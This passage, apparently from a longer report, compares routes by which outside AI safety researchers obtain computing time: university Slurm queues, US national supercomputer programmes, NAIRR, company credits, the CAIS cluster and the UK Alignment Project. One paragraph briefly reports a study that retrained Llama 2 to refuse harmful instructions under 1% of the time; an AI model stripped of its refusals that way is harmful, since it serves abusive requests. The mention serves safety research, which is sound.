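| Day 31, end of training | 4% | 0.25 |
| 2 days after the end | 2% | 0.50 |
| 4 days after the end | 1% | 0.71 |
| 8 days after the end | 0.25% | 0.92 |

Most of the fall in the group's fair-share factor comes in the first four days. A month of training lowers it hardly more than a week would, and about a week after training ends, it is nearly back where it started. With the 30-day half-life that the University of Surrey uses, the factor would fall only to 0.49 by day 31, but eight days later it would have recovered to just 0.55.

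The student's jobs probably wouldn't run continuously, though. As the group's fair-share factor drops, its jobs wait longer, it uses less, and the factor rises again. The student can't tell in advance how long the run will take. If every other group always wants its full share, the student's group will get roughly its own 2%, or two GPUs on average, and the run will take about two months. If the other groups are idle, it could take close to one month.

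Chicago also has a campus-wide cluster that allows jobs of up to 36 hours, and a University of Chicago guide for research fellows recommends it for long runs. The student would need 21 jobs there instead of 62.

### The same job at Mila

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has about 1,020 GPUs, going by the list in Mila's *Node profile description*. Its rules give a job less protection the larger and longer it is, as Mila's *Partitions* shows:

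| Partition | Most GPUs | Longest job | Preemptable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkillable | 1 | 2 days | Nothing |
| Short-unkillable | 4 | 3 hours | Nothing |
| Main | 2 | 5 days | Unkillable jobs |
| Long | No limit | 7 days | Unkillable and main jobs |

Mila has only 16 H100s and limits jobs on them to three hours, so the student would have to split the run into 248 jobs. On four A100s, the run would take 71 days of computing, or eleven jobs in the long partition. The same run on A100s would take 142 jobs under Chicago's 12-hour limit.

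A job with fewer scheduled stops is more exposed to interruption by other users. A smaller job in a higher-priority partition can displace the student's, which Mila kills without warning and puts back in the queue. According to Mila's *Advanced SLURM usage and Multiple GPU jobs*, users can choose a version of each partition that gives 120 seconds' warning, but Slurm then doesn't requeue the job, so the user's script has to. Long runs have to save checkpoints regularly because there is no warning by default.

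The unkillable partition seems to continue an older aim. Mila said in *Computing infrastructure and policies* (2021) that it tried to guarantee every student at least one GPU at all times. One GPU is not much, but a student with an unfashionable topic gets it on the same terms as everyone else.

Mila sends its researchers to Canada's national clusters for long-running and multi-GPU jobs. Its yearly allocation there gives their jobs higher priority in the queue but doesn't reserve any machines.

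### A simulation of 1,000 jobs

Better scheduling software can shorten some waits. Mamirov (2025), in *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs under several rules. Among the simple rules, first come, first served used the least of the GPUs' time, at 45%. Running the jobs that needed the fewest GPUs first used the most, at 67.4%, but 156 jobs waited more than 30 minutes, which Mamirov counts as starvation. The best rule overall used 78.2% and left 12 jobs waiting that long.

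That rule multiplies three factors:

score = 1/(1 + hours left) × waiting factor × 1/(1 + GPUs/4)

The waiting factor starts at 1 and reaches its maximum of 2 after 30 minutes. (As printed, it first drops to a third when a job has waited just over five minutes, which is presumably a mistake.) A half-hour job on one GPU scores 0.53 when it arrives, while a 12-hour job on four GPUs never scores more than 0.08, even after waiting a week. The simulation eventually ran out of short jobs, but new ones arrive every day on a real cluster, so the rule that did best against starvation could keep the student's job waiting indefinitely.

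The simulation is also far too short to test a long project. At the best rule's 25.8 jobs an hour, 1,000 jobs take about 39 hours, and only 5% of the jobs were longer than eight hours. That leaves no room for a 31-day run, or for a rush before a conference deadline or the end of a grant. A 30-minute wait matters to somebody debugging, but 62 such waits would delay the student by little more than a day. Mamirov also compared the new rules with simple ones, not with the mix of fair-share, age and job size that many Slurm clusters already use, so the gains for a university that switched might be much smaller than these figures.

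### Groups that buy their own machines

A group with money can avoid much of the queue by buying a server for the shared cluster and getting priority on it. At Chicago, the minimum cost is about $100,000. A suitable server with four H200 GPUs cost roughly $115,000 in autumn 2025, according to UChicago DSI's *Purchasing Policies*. Priority lasts as long as the grant that paid for the server, normally up to five years, or three years if the grant has no set timeline.

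That is a good price for a group that computes steadily. Four GPUs provide about 175,000 GPU-hours over five years, so each GPU-hour costs about $0.66 if the GPUs are always busy, excluding electricity and staff. Renting even an older H100 costs about $2 an hour. Owning GPUs also guarantees a research group access to particular ones for several years, which is more than OpenAI's quarterly budgets offer.

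How strong an owner's claim is depends on the university. At Chicago, owners' jobs move up the queue, but only interactive sessions can push out a job that is already running. At Stanford, owners' jobs displace other people's. Harvard Medical School's *O2 GPU Re-Queue Partition* warns users that this can happen at any time, without notice and more than once. Displacement may still be rare in practice. A 2020 analysis found that Slurm preempted fewer than 3% of jobs at Stanford, though that was before the boom in large language models.

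Groups without grants depend on leftover capacity. Stanford Research Computing gives every research group unlimited time on a free shared pool, but faculty own most of the cluster, and only other owners may use their idle machines. It also cannot let several groups pool their money for one server, so two small safety teams that each have half the price cannot buy one together. The University of Washington opens idle machines to all users of its cluster. GPU jobs there go back to the queue every eight or nine hours, according to the university, so the student's run would need between 83 and 93 stretches.

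Chicago has a cheaper option, which provides extra accounts but not priority. Affiliated faculty can pay $10,000 for two extra accounts for five years, according to UChicago DSI's *Affiliated Faculty Accounts*.

Research groups that own their hardware compete for compute partly through grant applications instead of the scheduler, and grants are getting harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26%. Research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed.

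Universities can also take turns. Empire AI, a consortium of ten institutions in New York, used to have "priority weeks" on part of its cluster. According to Harrison's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, the consortium halved the number of servers in the scheme because most jobs needed only one. It then moved every queue to fair-share in September 2025. Empire AI also caps each member at 96 of its 192 GPUs. Fair-share is probably better for most users, but somebody with one large experiment would want a week of priority.

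### How many GPUs academics use

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, mostly academics, and extracted data from thousands of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs. The median project in the survey took 123 days.

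These figures show what people used, not what they could get or what they needed. A researcher with four GPUs will tend to pick a project that fits on four. Papers also understate the total. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and 65 of the authors had used more than they reported, partly on experiments left out of the paper.

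Direct surveys of access are older. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, who could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and in some cases for weeks. One reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said that waits got much longer near deadlines. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% couldn't run one job across several servers. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026. An earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers, *Resource Democratization*, found more concern about talent and data than about compute, though attitudes may well have changed since then.

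University computing capacity is growing more slowly than industry's. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts growth at about 18% a year at universities and 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity would multiply by 1.6 over three years and industrial capacity by 5.6.

### Safety research on a university cluster

Fair-share queues are good for unfashionable safety research because they rank jobs without considering the topic. Researchers don't have to convince a manager that their question matters to a product, but they are limited in how large an experiment they can run.

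These queues best suit projects made up of many small runs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) is an interpretability study, meaning it examines how models work internally. It involved 2,160 training runs of small models on tasks such as sorting, which took an estimated 260 to 415 GPU-hours in total. Four GPUs could complete them in less than five days, and an interruption would waste little work.

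*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used about 150 GPU-hours on rented and free GPUs and about 100 hours on an Apple computer, plus untimed control runs on H100 servers. A later round of 81 runs, some on models with around a billion parameters, took about 45 hours on a single H100. These runs averaged about half an hour each and would fit even in Chicago's protected tier.

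A long study of deception might require training a series of larger models from scratch, which is much harder. Ten models the size of the student's would need about 30,000 GPU-hours, or 310 days on four H100s without any waiting. A group held to an average of two GPUs would need about 20 months. A determined student could finish within a doctorate if the software always resumed properly and the rest of the group put up with the queue. Ten models of 6.9 billion parameters would take 320 days on eight H100s, half of the H100s in Chicago's cluster.

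Researchers can still test or fine-tune larger models that companies have released for download, but they can't train anything near the scale of OpenAI's Astra. For experiments in between, a group has to buy machines or apply for computing time elsewhere, such as at a national supercomputing centre or on the Center for AI Safety's cluster.

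## National supercomputers and their peer-review committees

A safety team that has outgrown its university's cluster can apply to a national computing centre, where scientists review proposals for computing time. The US Department of Energy runs two of the largest machines that outsiders can apply to use, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The department shares them mainly through INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which awards up to 60% of the available time on each.

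### How INCITE chooses projects

INCITE accepts proposals from universities, national laboratories, companies and federal agencies, in any country and with any source of funding. Computing time is free unless a team wants to keep its results proprietary, in which case it pays the full cost. An award consists of computing time, storage and technical help, so the team needs other funding to pay its researchers.

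Applicants write up to 15 pages about the scientific problem, their methods and their team, and must show that they can't do the computing anywhere else (INCITE, 2026). Each proposal then goes through two reviews. A panel of international experts in the relevant discipline judges its scientific merit, its milestones and the number of hours requested. Staff at the computing centres judge whether the team's software can use the machine effectively. A committee of the centres' directors and other managers makes the final selection from the panels' rankings, giving most weight to potential impact.

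Awards last one to three years. Each multi-year project has a yearly renewal review, which covers whether the team met its milestones, whether it is on track for the next ones and whether the scope has changed. INCITE also sets aside 10% of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project.

INCITE measures computing time in node-hours, where one node-hour is one server (a node) in use for an hour. For 2026, it received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total, and approved 75 projects after a four-month review (INCITE, 2025). The awards in its published project summaries (INCITE, 2026) add up to roughly 70 million node-hours, about half the amount requested.

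Applicants thus had about an even chance of success, compared with 19% for research proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2025. The comparison makes INCITE look less selective than it is, because teams that can't yet run on such a machine probably don't apply. Also, 19 of the summaries describe renewals. If the 143 proposals included renewals and all of those succeeded, about 45% of new proposals succeeded.

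### Awards too large for most safety projects

INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine. Frontier's software counts eight GPUs in each node, so 500,000 node-hours there is 4 million GPU-hours. Frontier's GPUs are older and slower than H100s. If each is a fifth as fast, the award equals 800,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million to rent.

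The table applies the same assumption to the series of experimental models that would take a university group most of a year or longer.

| Project | H100-hours | Frontier node-hours | Share of a 500,000 node-hour award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 2.8 billion parameters | 3,000 | 1,900 | 0.4% |
| Ten models of 2.8 billion | 30,000 | 19,000 | 4% |
| Ten models of 6.9 billion | 61,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
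| 250 models of 2.8 billion | 744,000 | 465,000 | 93% |

A ten-model series is a large project for a university but tiny by INCITE's standards. The programme tells teams that another route may suit them better if they want less than a fifth of the average award and have no strong case for needing such a machine. The average award on Frontier for 2026 was about 740,000 node-hours, so the cut-off is near 150,000, which is eight times what the ten smaller models need.

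A safety team could instead apply to train many more models. Randy Churchill's group at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received 600,000 Frontier node-hours to generate training data for an AI model of plasma turbulence. The group plans more than a million simulations, which leaves at most 0.6 node-hours, or about five GPU-hours, for each. INCITE evidently accepts a campaign of small runs if the total allocation is large enough. With the same award, a safety team could train about 320 models of 2.8 billion parameters, enough to vary several training conditions at once and repeat each combination. The team would need a scientific reason for training that many models and enough people to analyse them.

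### The department's two other routes

Teams whose projects don't fit INCITE can apply to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's office for advanced computing research. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), ALCC receives 10% to 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines. Teams can request time for up to three years, subject to renewal.

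ALCC takes back a share of unused hours on fixed dates (1 November and 1 March for the 2026–27 year). This keeps hours from going to waste at the end of the year, but it hurts a team that spends months preparing one large experiment. Such a team would do better under a budget that carries over, like the one in the Ai2 example. ALCC does announce the dates in advance, so the team can at least plan around them.

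The centres' directors allocate the rest of the time at their discretion and accept requests all year. Teams often use this time to adapt their software and collect the performance measurements that an INCITE proposal needs. Adapting software can be an obstacle for safety researchers, since much AI software was written for NVIDIA's chips, while Frontier has AMD GPUs and Aurora has Intel ones. Discretionary time alone may be enough for a small study.

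### Queue rules after the award

A team awarded node-hours still has to submit its jobs to a queue, where some kinds of work get priority over others. The award doesn't reserve particular machines.

On Aurora, a job's priority depends on its size, its length, the type of award behind it and whether the project has hours left, according to the *Queue and Scheduling Policy* of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF). Larger jobs rank higher, and shorter jobs gain priority faster while they wait. At the start of most weeks, on what it calls Big Run Day, the ALCF gives extra priority to very large jobs submitted by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

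A project that has used up its hours can keep running, usually at low priority. But for the first 11 months of the year, jobs that use at least 20% of Aurora stay in the regular queues until the project has consumed 125% of its award. A project with a million node-hours could get another 250,000. One research group has run on 60,000 of Aurora's GPUs at once, so 20% of the machine is at least 12,000 GPUs. The extra time isn't guaranteed. The ALCF notes that projects that exhaust their awards early are the most likely to benefit, so a team that spends most of the year preparing will probably get none.

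These rules suit a single large training run better than a study that trains one small model, examines it and then decides what to train next. A team that knows all its experiments in advance can combine them into one job, for example by training 300 models on 40 GPUs each, for a total of 12,000 GPUs. However, GPUs whose models finish early sit idle until the last model is done, and that idle time counts against the project's allocation.

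Oak Ridge also lets projects exceed their awards. *Best Practices 2025* (2025), from Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF), explains that the facility then lowers their priority or limits their jobs so that projects with hours remaining go first. Oak Ridge gives no refunds, though it can delay the drop in priority.

A team that needs Frontier at a particular time can request a reservation under the rules in the OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. The whole period counts against the project's allocation whether or not it uses the machines, so reserving 2,000 nodes for eight hours uses 16,000 node-hours. If the project uses fewer than half of the reserved nodes for more than 30 minutes, the OLCF cancels the reservation. Researchers therefore have little reason to hold idle machines, unlike under Ai2's old rules. For urgent jobs that don't need a fixed time, the OLCF recommends requesting a priority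 boost instead.

Every INCITE project has to work at a scale few safety teams are used to. An award of 500,000 node-hours, spread evenly over a year, would keep 57 nodes, or about 456 GPUs, running day and night. On 2,000 nodes, it would last just over ten days.

### AI research among the 2026 awards

INCITE's largest award for 2026, just over 3 million node-hours, went to AuroraGPT, an Argonne project that builds language models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. Another team is adapting Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's downloadable 400-billion-parameter model, to reason about networks of genes and proteins. A third is building a 100-billion-parameter model to read veterans' medical records. At least nine of the 75 project summaries describe building or extending a large general-purpose model for some branch of science.

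None of the 75 describes an AI safety project. Three come close in vocabulary:

- AuroraGPT plans to produce "aligned" chat models, using the ordinary training that makes a model follow instructions.
- A project on turbulence promises a "trustworthy" model, mainly in the sense that it should give reliable results for flows it hasn't seen before.
- The medical-records project will develop ways to explain its model's output to clinicians. This is the nearest of the three to safety research, but it is a small part of the work.

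INCITE publishes summaries of winning proposals only, so it isn't clear why there are no safety projects. Reviewers may have rejected some, or nobody may have applied. This may be partly because the call, though it welcomes AI proposals, mainly presents AI as a way to make discoveries in science and engineering and doesn't list safe or trustworthy AI among its topics. A study of how models come to deceive would most naturally fall under computer science, but only two of the 75 summaries list that field. One is for AuroraGPT and the other is about quantum computing.

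The Llama project is still encouraging for safety researchers, because a team with a similar award could fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter model and study how its behaviour changes. Four university GPUs are far too few for that. The team would have to use a released model, since a company is unlikely to put its secret models on a machine shared with outsiders.

### The National AI Research Resource and ACCESS

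The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant for AI researchers who need less than a supercomputer. NSF launched it in January 2024 as a pilot, with partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (SDSC, 2026). According to NSF, the centre will run NAIRR's website, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing. Even if the whole award, $7 million a year, were spent on renting H100s, it would pay for only about 400 of them, so researchers will still depend on what those organizations contribute. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), published by Granted, a company that helps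 people find grants, describes the pilot as a patchwork of federal supercomputers and companies' cloud credits that relied heavily on goodwill.

NAIRR's stated purpose fits long-horizon safety research better than INCITE's does. NSF says NAIRR supports "early, high-risk, high-reward research activities" long before they are commercially viable. The theme of the pilot's first call, in early 2024, was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects that May. The theme included privacy and model accuracy, so some of the 35 may not have been safety research in the narrower sense.

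Timing may be another advantage. Granted describes a monthly allocation cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions. If NAIRR keeps to that schedule, a team that misses one round waits a month instead of a year.

NSF also pays for ACCESS, a programme that gives researchers time on university-based supercomputers. When ACCESS opened in 2022, it had four tiers, and the effort of applying rose with the size of the request:

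| Tier | What applicants wrote |
|---|---|
| Explore | A short description |
| Discover | One page |
| Accelerate | Three pages, which a panel reviewed |
| Maximize | Up to ten pages, with deadlines twice a year |

This arrangement lets a team test an idea before it has to convince a committee. A safety researcher could train one or two small models on the lowest tier, then use the results to apply for more. Discretionary time is a similar first step for INCITE, but the next step up is much larger.

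### Europe and Britain

The European Union's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, also varies its application process with the size of the request. In 2025 it opened three routes to its AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with support for AI developers. Playground is for newcomers, Fast Lane is for experienced supercomputer users, and Large Scale is for the biggest requests. All three are for companies, especially start-ups and small firms. A safety start-up could use them, but an academic safety team would have to apply through the separate call for scientific projects.

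In 2023 the British government promised its new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute can therefore claim time on these machines without winning a new competition for each project. This priority doesn't automatically extend to academics working on the same questions, though the institute funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project.

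### Committees compared with managers

The best evidence for committees is the kind of research they support. The third-largest INCITE award for 2026, of 2.85 million node-hours, went to a Princeton-led team that simulates exploding stars and describes its project as the culmination of a decades-long quest. The project has no product or customers, so a company that needed its GPUs to train its next model would probably not give it any. INCITE also supports commercial work. Type One Energy, a company that designs fusion power plants, received 1.1 million node-hours to study its own design.

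Committees also review projects less often than managers do. A three-year INCITE project faces two renewal reviews, while a project under quarterly budgets like OpenAI's would face eleven. If a project has a 90% chance of passing each review, as in the OpenAI example, the INCITE project has an 81% chance of reaching the end and the quarterly one has a 31% chance. The review criteria are also public, so a team knows what it has to show.

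Milestones are a risk for research with uncertain results, but a team can reduce that risk by promising work it can complete whatever the results, such as training and testing 100 models by December. If it promises to find out when deception appears, a year without a clear answer will look like failure. Careful milestones give less protection to a team that changes direction, since reviewers look at changes in scope. A safety team may well want to change its plans halfway through because its first models behaved unexpectedly or a new kind of model has appeared.

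Some teams do win repeated competitions for the same line of research, though the summaries leave out groups that lost. The group working on veterans' medical records used an earlier INCITE allocation to train models of 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters, and won a new award to build the much larger one.

Technical readiness is probably a bigger barrier for safety researchers than the lack of a product. INCITE rates readiness on performance measurements, development plans or both, so a new method isn't automatically disqualified. But several of the winning teams had already shown that their software runs well at large scale. The turbulence team had used 32,768 GPUs on Frontier, and a Stanford team that studies how drugs act on cells had used more than 20,000 of the machine's GPU units. A safety group that has never used more than four GPUs would need an engineer and months of discretionary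 time to produce comparable evidence. The test is reasonable because software that scales badly can waste thousands of GPUs at once, but it favours established methods. Some studies of grant review have found that reviewers also mark down novel proposals.

The calendar is the other main drawback. New proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, and the awards begin on 1 February 2027, so a team that applied on the last day has to wait seven and a half months. If the next round keeps the same dates, a team that was ready a day after the deadline could not start until February 2028, more than 19 months later.

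AI can change a lot during that time. Anyone who applied in June 2026 wrote the proposal before OpenAI released Astra in September. That is a serious problem for a team that wants to test its methods on the newest models. It matters much less to a team that trains its own models from scratch to learn when deception first appears, provided the machines are available when the team is ready and its computing hours last until it has an answer.

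## Cloud credits and clusters reserved for outside safety researchers

National supercomputers suit very large projects, and applying for time on one takes months. Outside safety researchers who need less compute, or need it sooner, can seek compute credits from technology companies. These credits are grants that researchers can spend only on the provider's machines or models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a GPU cluster for safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund that offers both money and compute.

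### What researchers can do with each kind of credit

Model-access credits pay for the use of a company's finished models through its API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send a model thousands of questions and record the answers. This is enough to study how a model behaves, such as how often it hides a mistake from its user. But the model runs on the company's machines, and researchers see only its output. They can't inspect the calculations behind an answer or retrain the model under different conditions.

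Researchers who run experiments on training need computing hardware. Unless they train a model from scratch, they also need the weights of an existing one, which are the numbers set during its training. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable GPUs can retrain these open-weight models or study their internal activity.

Two projects listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* needed different kinds of access. One produced a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. It works from the model's answers, so API credits could pay for this kind of study. The other cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. The researchers had to retrain the model, which they could do because Meta had released its weights.

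Some companies sell retraining as a service, so researchers don't have to manage any machines. Thinking Machines Lab's service is called Tinker. In August 2026, the company offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One experiment it suggested was retraining a model to get better at defending computer systems while improving as little as possible at attacking them.

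### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in API credits. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a university or other research organization, though nonprofits can also apply, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits. A researcher who just misses the March review may wait until July or August. The credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI doesn't extend or renew them.

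A thousand dollars would cover less than half a day of AI use by the median member of OpenAI's research organization in the autumn of 2026.

The grant can still pay for a useful small study. Suppose it costs $2 to run a model through a simulated office task and check whether it cheats. The grant then buys 500 trials, enough to test two models under five sets of instructions, with 50 repeats of each combination. A longer study might run 250 trials on every important new model for two years. If a new one appeared every two months, the study would cost $6,000. That isn't much for a research project, but it is six times the grant, and the study would run twice as long as the credits last.

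Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment. In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* set out a short application in which researchers named their institution, linked to their past alignment work and described their plan in two or three sentences. Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days.

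Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered selected researchers up to $20,000 in API credits a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. The monthly maximum is 20 times OpenAI's entire grant.

OpenAI's credits work only on publicly available models, and Anthropic's programme excludes nonpublic and experimental ones, so researchers who rely on these credits can't test a model before its public release. API jobs that run in a few seconds are too short to be preempted, but a company can withdraw a model halfway through a study, and the researcher then can't repeat the earlier tests.

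### Machines and credits from Google

Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers machines. According to the programme's *FAQ*, Google approves applicants on a rolling basis and grants them free TPU quota "on a temporary basis", which they can start using within minutes. Researchers pay for data storage and for the small ordinary computers that control the TPUs. In return, they must share their research publicly and send Google detailed feedback.

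A user's setup guide, awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, says that the quota usually lasts 30 days and is valid only in one particular Google data-centre zone. Part of it may be for spot machines, which Google can take back at any moment. On four TPUs as fast as H100s, the quota would expire a day before the student's 31-day training run finished, even without an interruption. A study of half-hour runs would fit easily, because each interrupted run would lose at most half an hour of computing.

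Google also gives faculty and PhD candidates credits for its ordinary cloud services. Researchers can't transfer these credits to one another, whereas colleagues at Google Brain could pool theirs. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require researchers to activate an award within 60 days of the start date in their application. The credits expire 365 days after the researcher redeems them, though Google may extend them if asked in time.

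The activation date matters to a team that needs a long time to prepare. A team that takes ten months to build its experiment has about two months left to use the credits if it redeems them on the first day, and about four if it waits the full 60 days.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

CAIS lends its computing cluster for free, but only for research on machine learning safety. The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a support team helps its users.

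The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster is now hard to get into. At one stage, the form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* said that limited capacity made the cluster "primarily for professors" and that CAIS was not accepting applications. By September 2025, CAIS had reopened it to new outside users, but only those with AI safety grants from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, so the main competition is for the grant. According to CAIS's *Getting Started*, the head of an eligible research group writes to an administrator to get access.

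Groups with access share the machines through a Slurm queue much like a university's, which ranks jobs by size, waiting time and fair-share, according to *What is Slurm?* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS decides what counts as safety research when it grants access, and a job's topic does not affect its place in the queue after that.

For a long study, this cluster is much better than the four GPUs typical at a university. Training ten models of 2.8 billion parameters each takes about 68,000 GPU-hours on A100s, or 11 days on the whole cluster. If 16 groups were equally active, each would average 16 GPUs and could train all ten models in about six months. The university group limited to two H100s would need about 20 months.

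The cluster had served around 350 researchers by the end of 2024, and they had produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). CAIS names professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich among the users. If all 256 GPUs had been busy throughout 2024, the average paper that year would have used about 29,000 GPU-hours, so the ten-model series would take as much computing as two or three average papers. A two-year experiment would look like a poor use of the machines if judged by the number of papers.

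A paper count also depends on what CAIS accepts as safety research. Its list of supported projects includes a study of whether AI systems deceive and seek power, and a method for detecting Android malware. CAIS accepts projects outside its main topics if the applicant can justify their effect on machine-learning safety. CAIS staff have argued in their own research that most safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capabilities, and that much "safety" work therefore doesn't measure or improve anything distinct. An operator who reserves machines for safety still has to judge whether each proposal does.

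### How the Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects

The Alignment Project is a larger and more formal programme. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). This was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder, had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

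Applicants first sent the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A panel that excluded these researchers assessed the final proposals.

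The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with about half at INCITE. Almost all rejections were based on the short form, and 59% of shortlisted applications were funded.

The UK AI Security Institute's timetable allowed at most ten weeks between the deadline and a decision, and the institute wanted each project to start within about a month of that decision. This leaves a team that wins a grant no time to recruit researchers before its project starts, a drawback raised in a question in the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

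AISI announced the winners in February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft also began backing the project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and total funding rose to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That would average £450,000 per project across 60 projects.

The winners probably need very different amounts of computing. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design incentives and rules for AI systems, which is mostly theory. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, to learn whether it can steer a model away from misaligned solutions.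 The Stanford project is the closest of the three to the long experiments that universities and companies find hard to accommodate, because it depends on training models at what AISI calls "meaningful scale".

If AWS supplied the full £5 million in credits and the 60 projects shared it equally, each would get about $108,000 (at $1.30 to the pound). At $2 an hour, that buys 54,000 H100-hours, nearly twice what the ten-model series requires. At $4 an hour, it buys 27,000, slightly too few. The theorists probably need much less than an equal share, so an experimental team could get more.

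### Rules on time and spending

The Alignment Project's documents differ on how long a project should last. The answers to applicants' questions recommend 4 to 6 months for projects that the UK AI Security Institute funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the institute, assumes 4 to 6 months throughout. It limits spending on cloud computing in proportion to that period and rules out equipment for long-term use, so a team can't use such a grant to buy a server and keep it for five years, as a University of Chicago research group can with other money.

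AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A team that rents GPUs with its grant money therefore has to pay for a large training run before AISI reimburses it. A university can usually manage that, but a small nonprofit may not have the cash. AWS credits avoid this problem because they cover the bill, so the team doesn't have to pay it.

The Alignment Project has also been hard for applicants to plan around. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round would open in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants.

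AISI's smaller Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, with requests for compute considered case by case, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

### Compute for longer than a year

Most programmes with a stated duration end within a year. One of the shortest, the AI Alignment Foundation's fellowship, pays for six people's cloud GPUs and API credits for eight weeks, according to AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026). Full projects under the NAIRR pilot typically last 12 months, according to UCR Research Computing's *KB008*.

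In July 2026, OpenAI made a longer offer that gives 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced ChatGPT models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Anyone who joined at the start gets about 17 months.

| Programme | What it provides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU Research Cloud | TPUs | Usually 30 days |
| AI Alignment Foundation fellowship | Cloud GPUs and API credits | 8 weeks |
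| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | API credits | 12 months |
| Google Cloud research credits | Cloud services | 365 days, unless Google extends them |
| NAIRR pilot, full projects | Computing time or API credits | Typically 12 months |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT offer to academics | Use of ChatGPT | Up to about 17 months |
| Alignment Project | Money and cloud credits | 6 to 24 months recommended |

ChatGPT could help a safety researcher write code or analyse results, but it doesn't include compute for training models. Only the Alignment Project offers compute for training experiments in projects that may run for more than a year. But its guidance for applicants doesn't specify how long the credits stay valid, so a team planning a two-year study should get the period confirmed in writing.

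CAIS's description of the cluster sets no end date, and a group with access may well be able to use it for years. But the group's share of the machines changes with the queue, and it gets no fixed amount of GPU time, so it could start a series of experiments planned for two years without knowing whether they would take two years or three.

### When a lab pays for research on its own models

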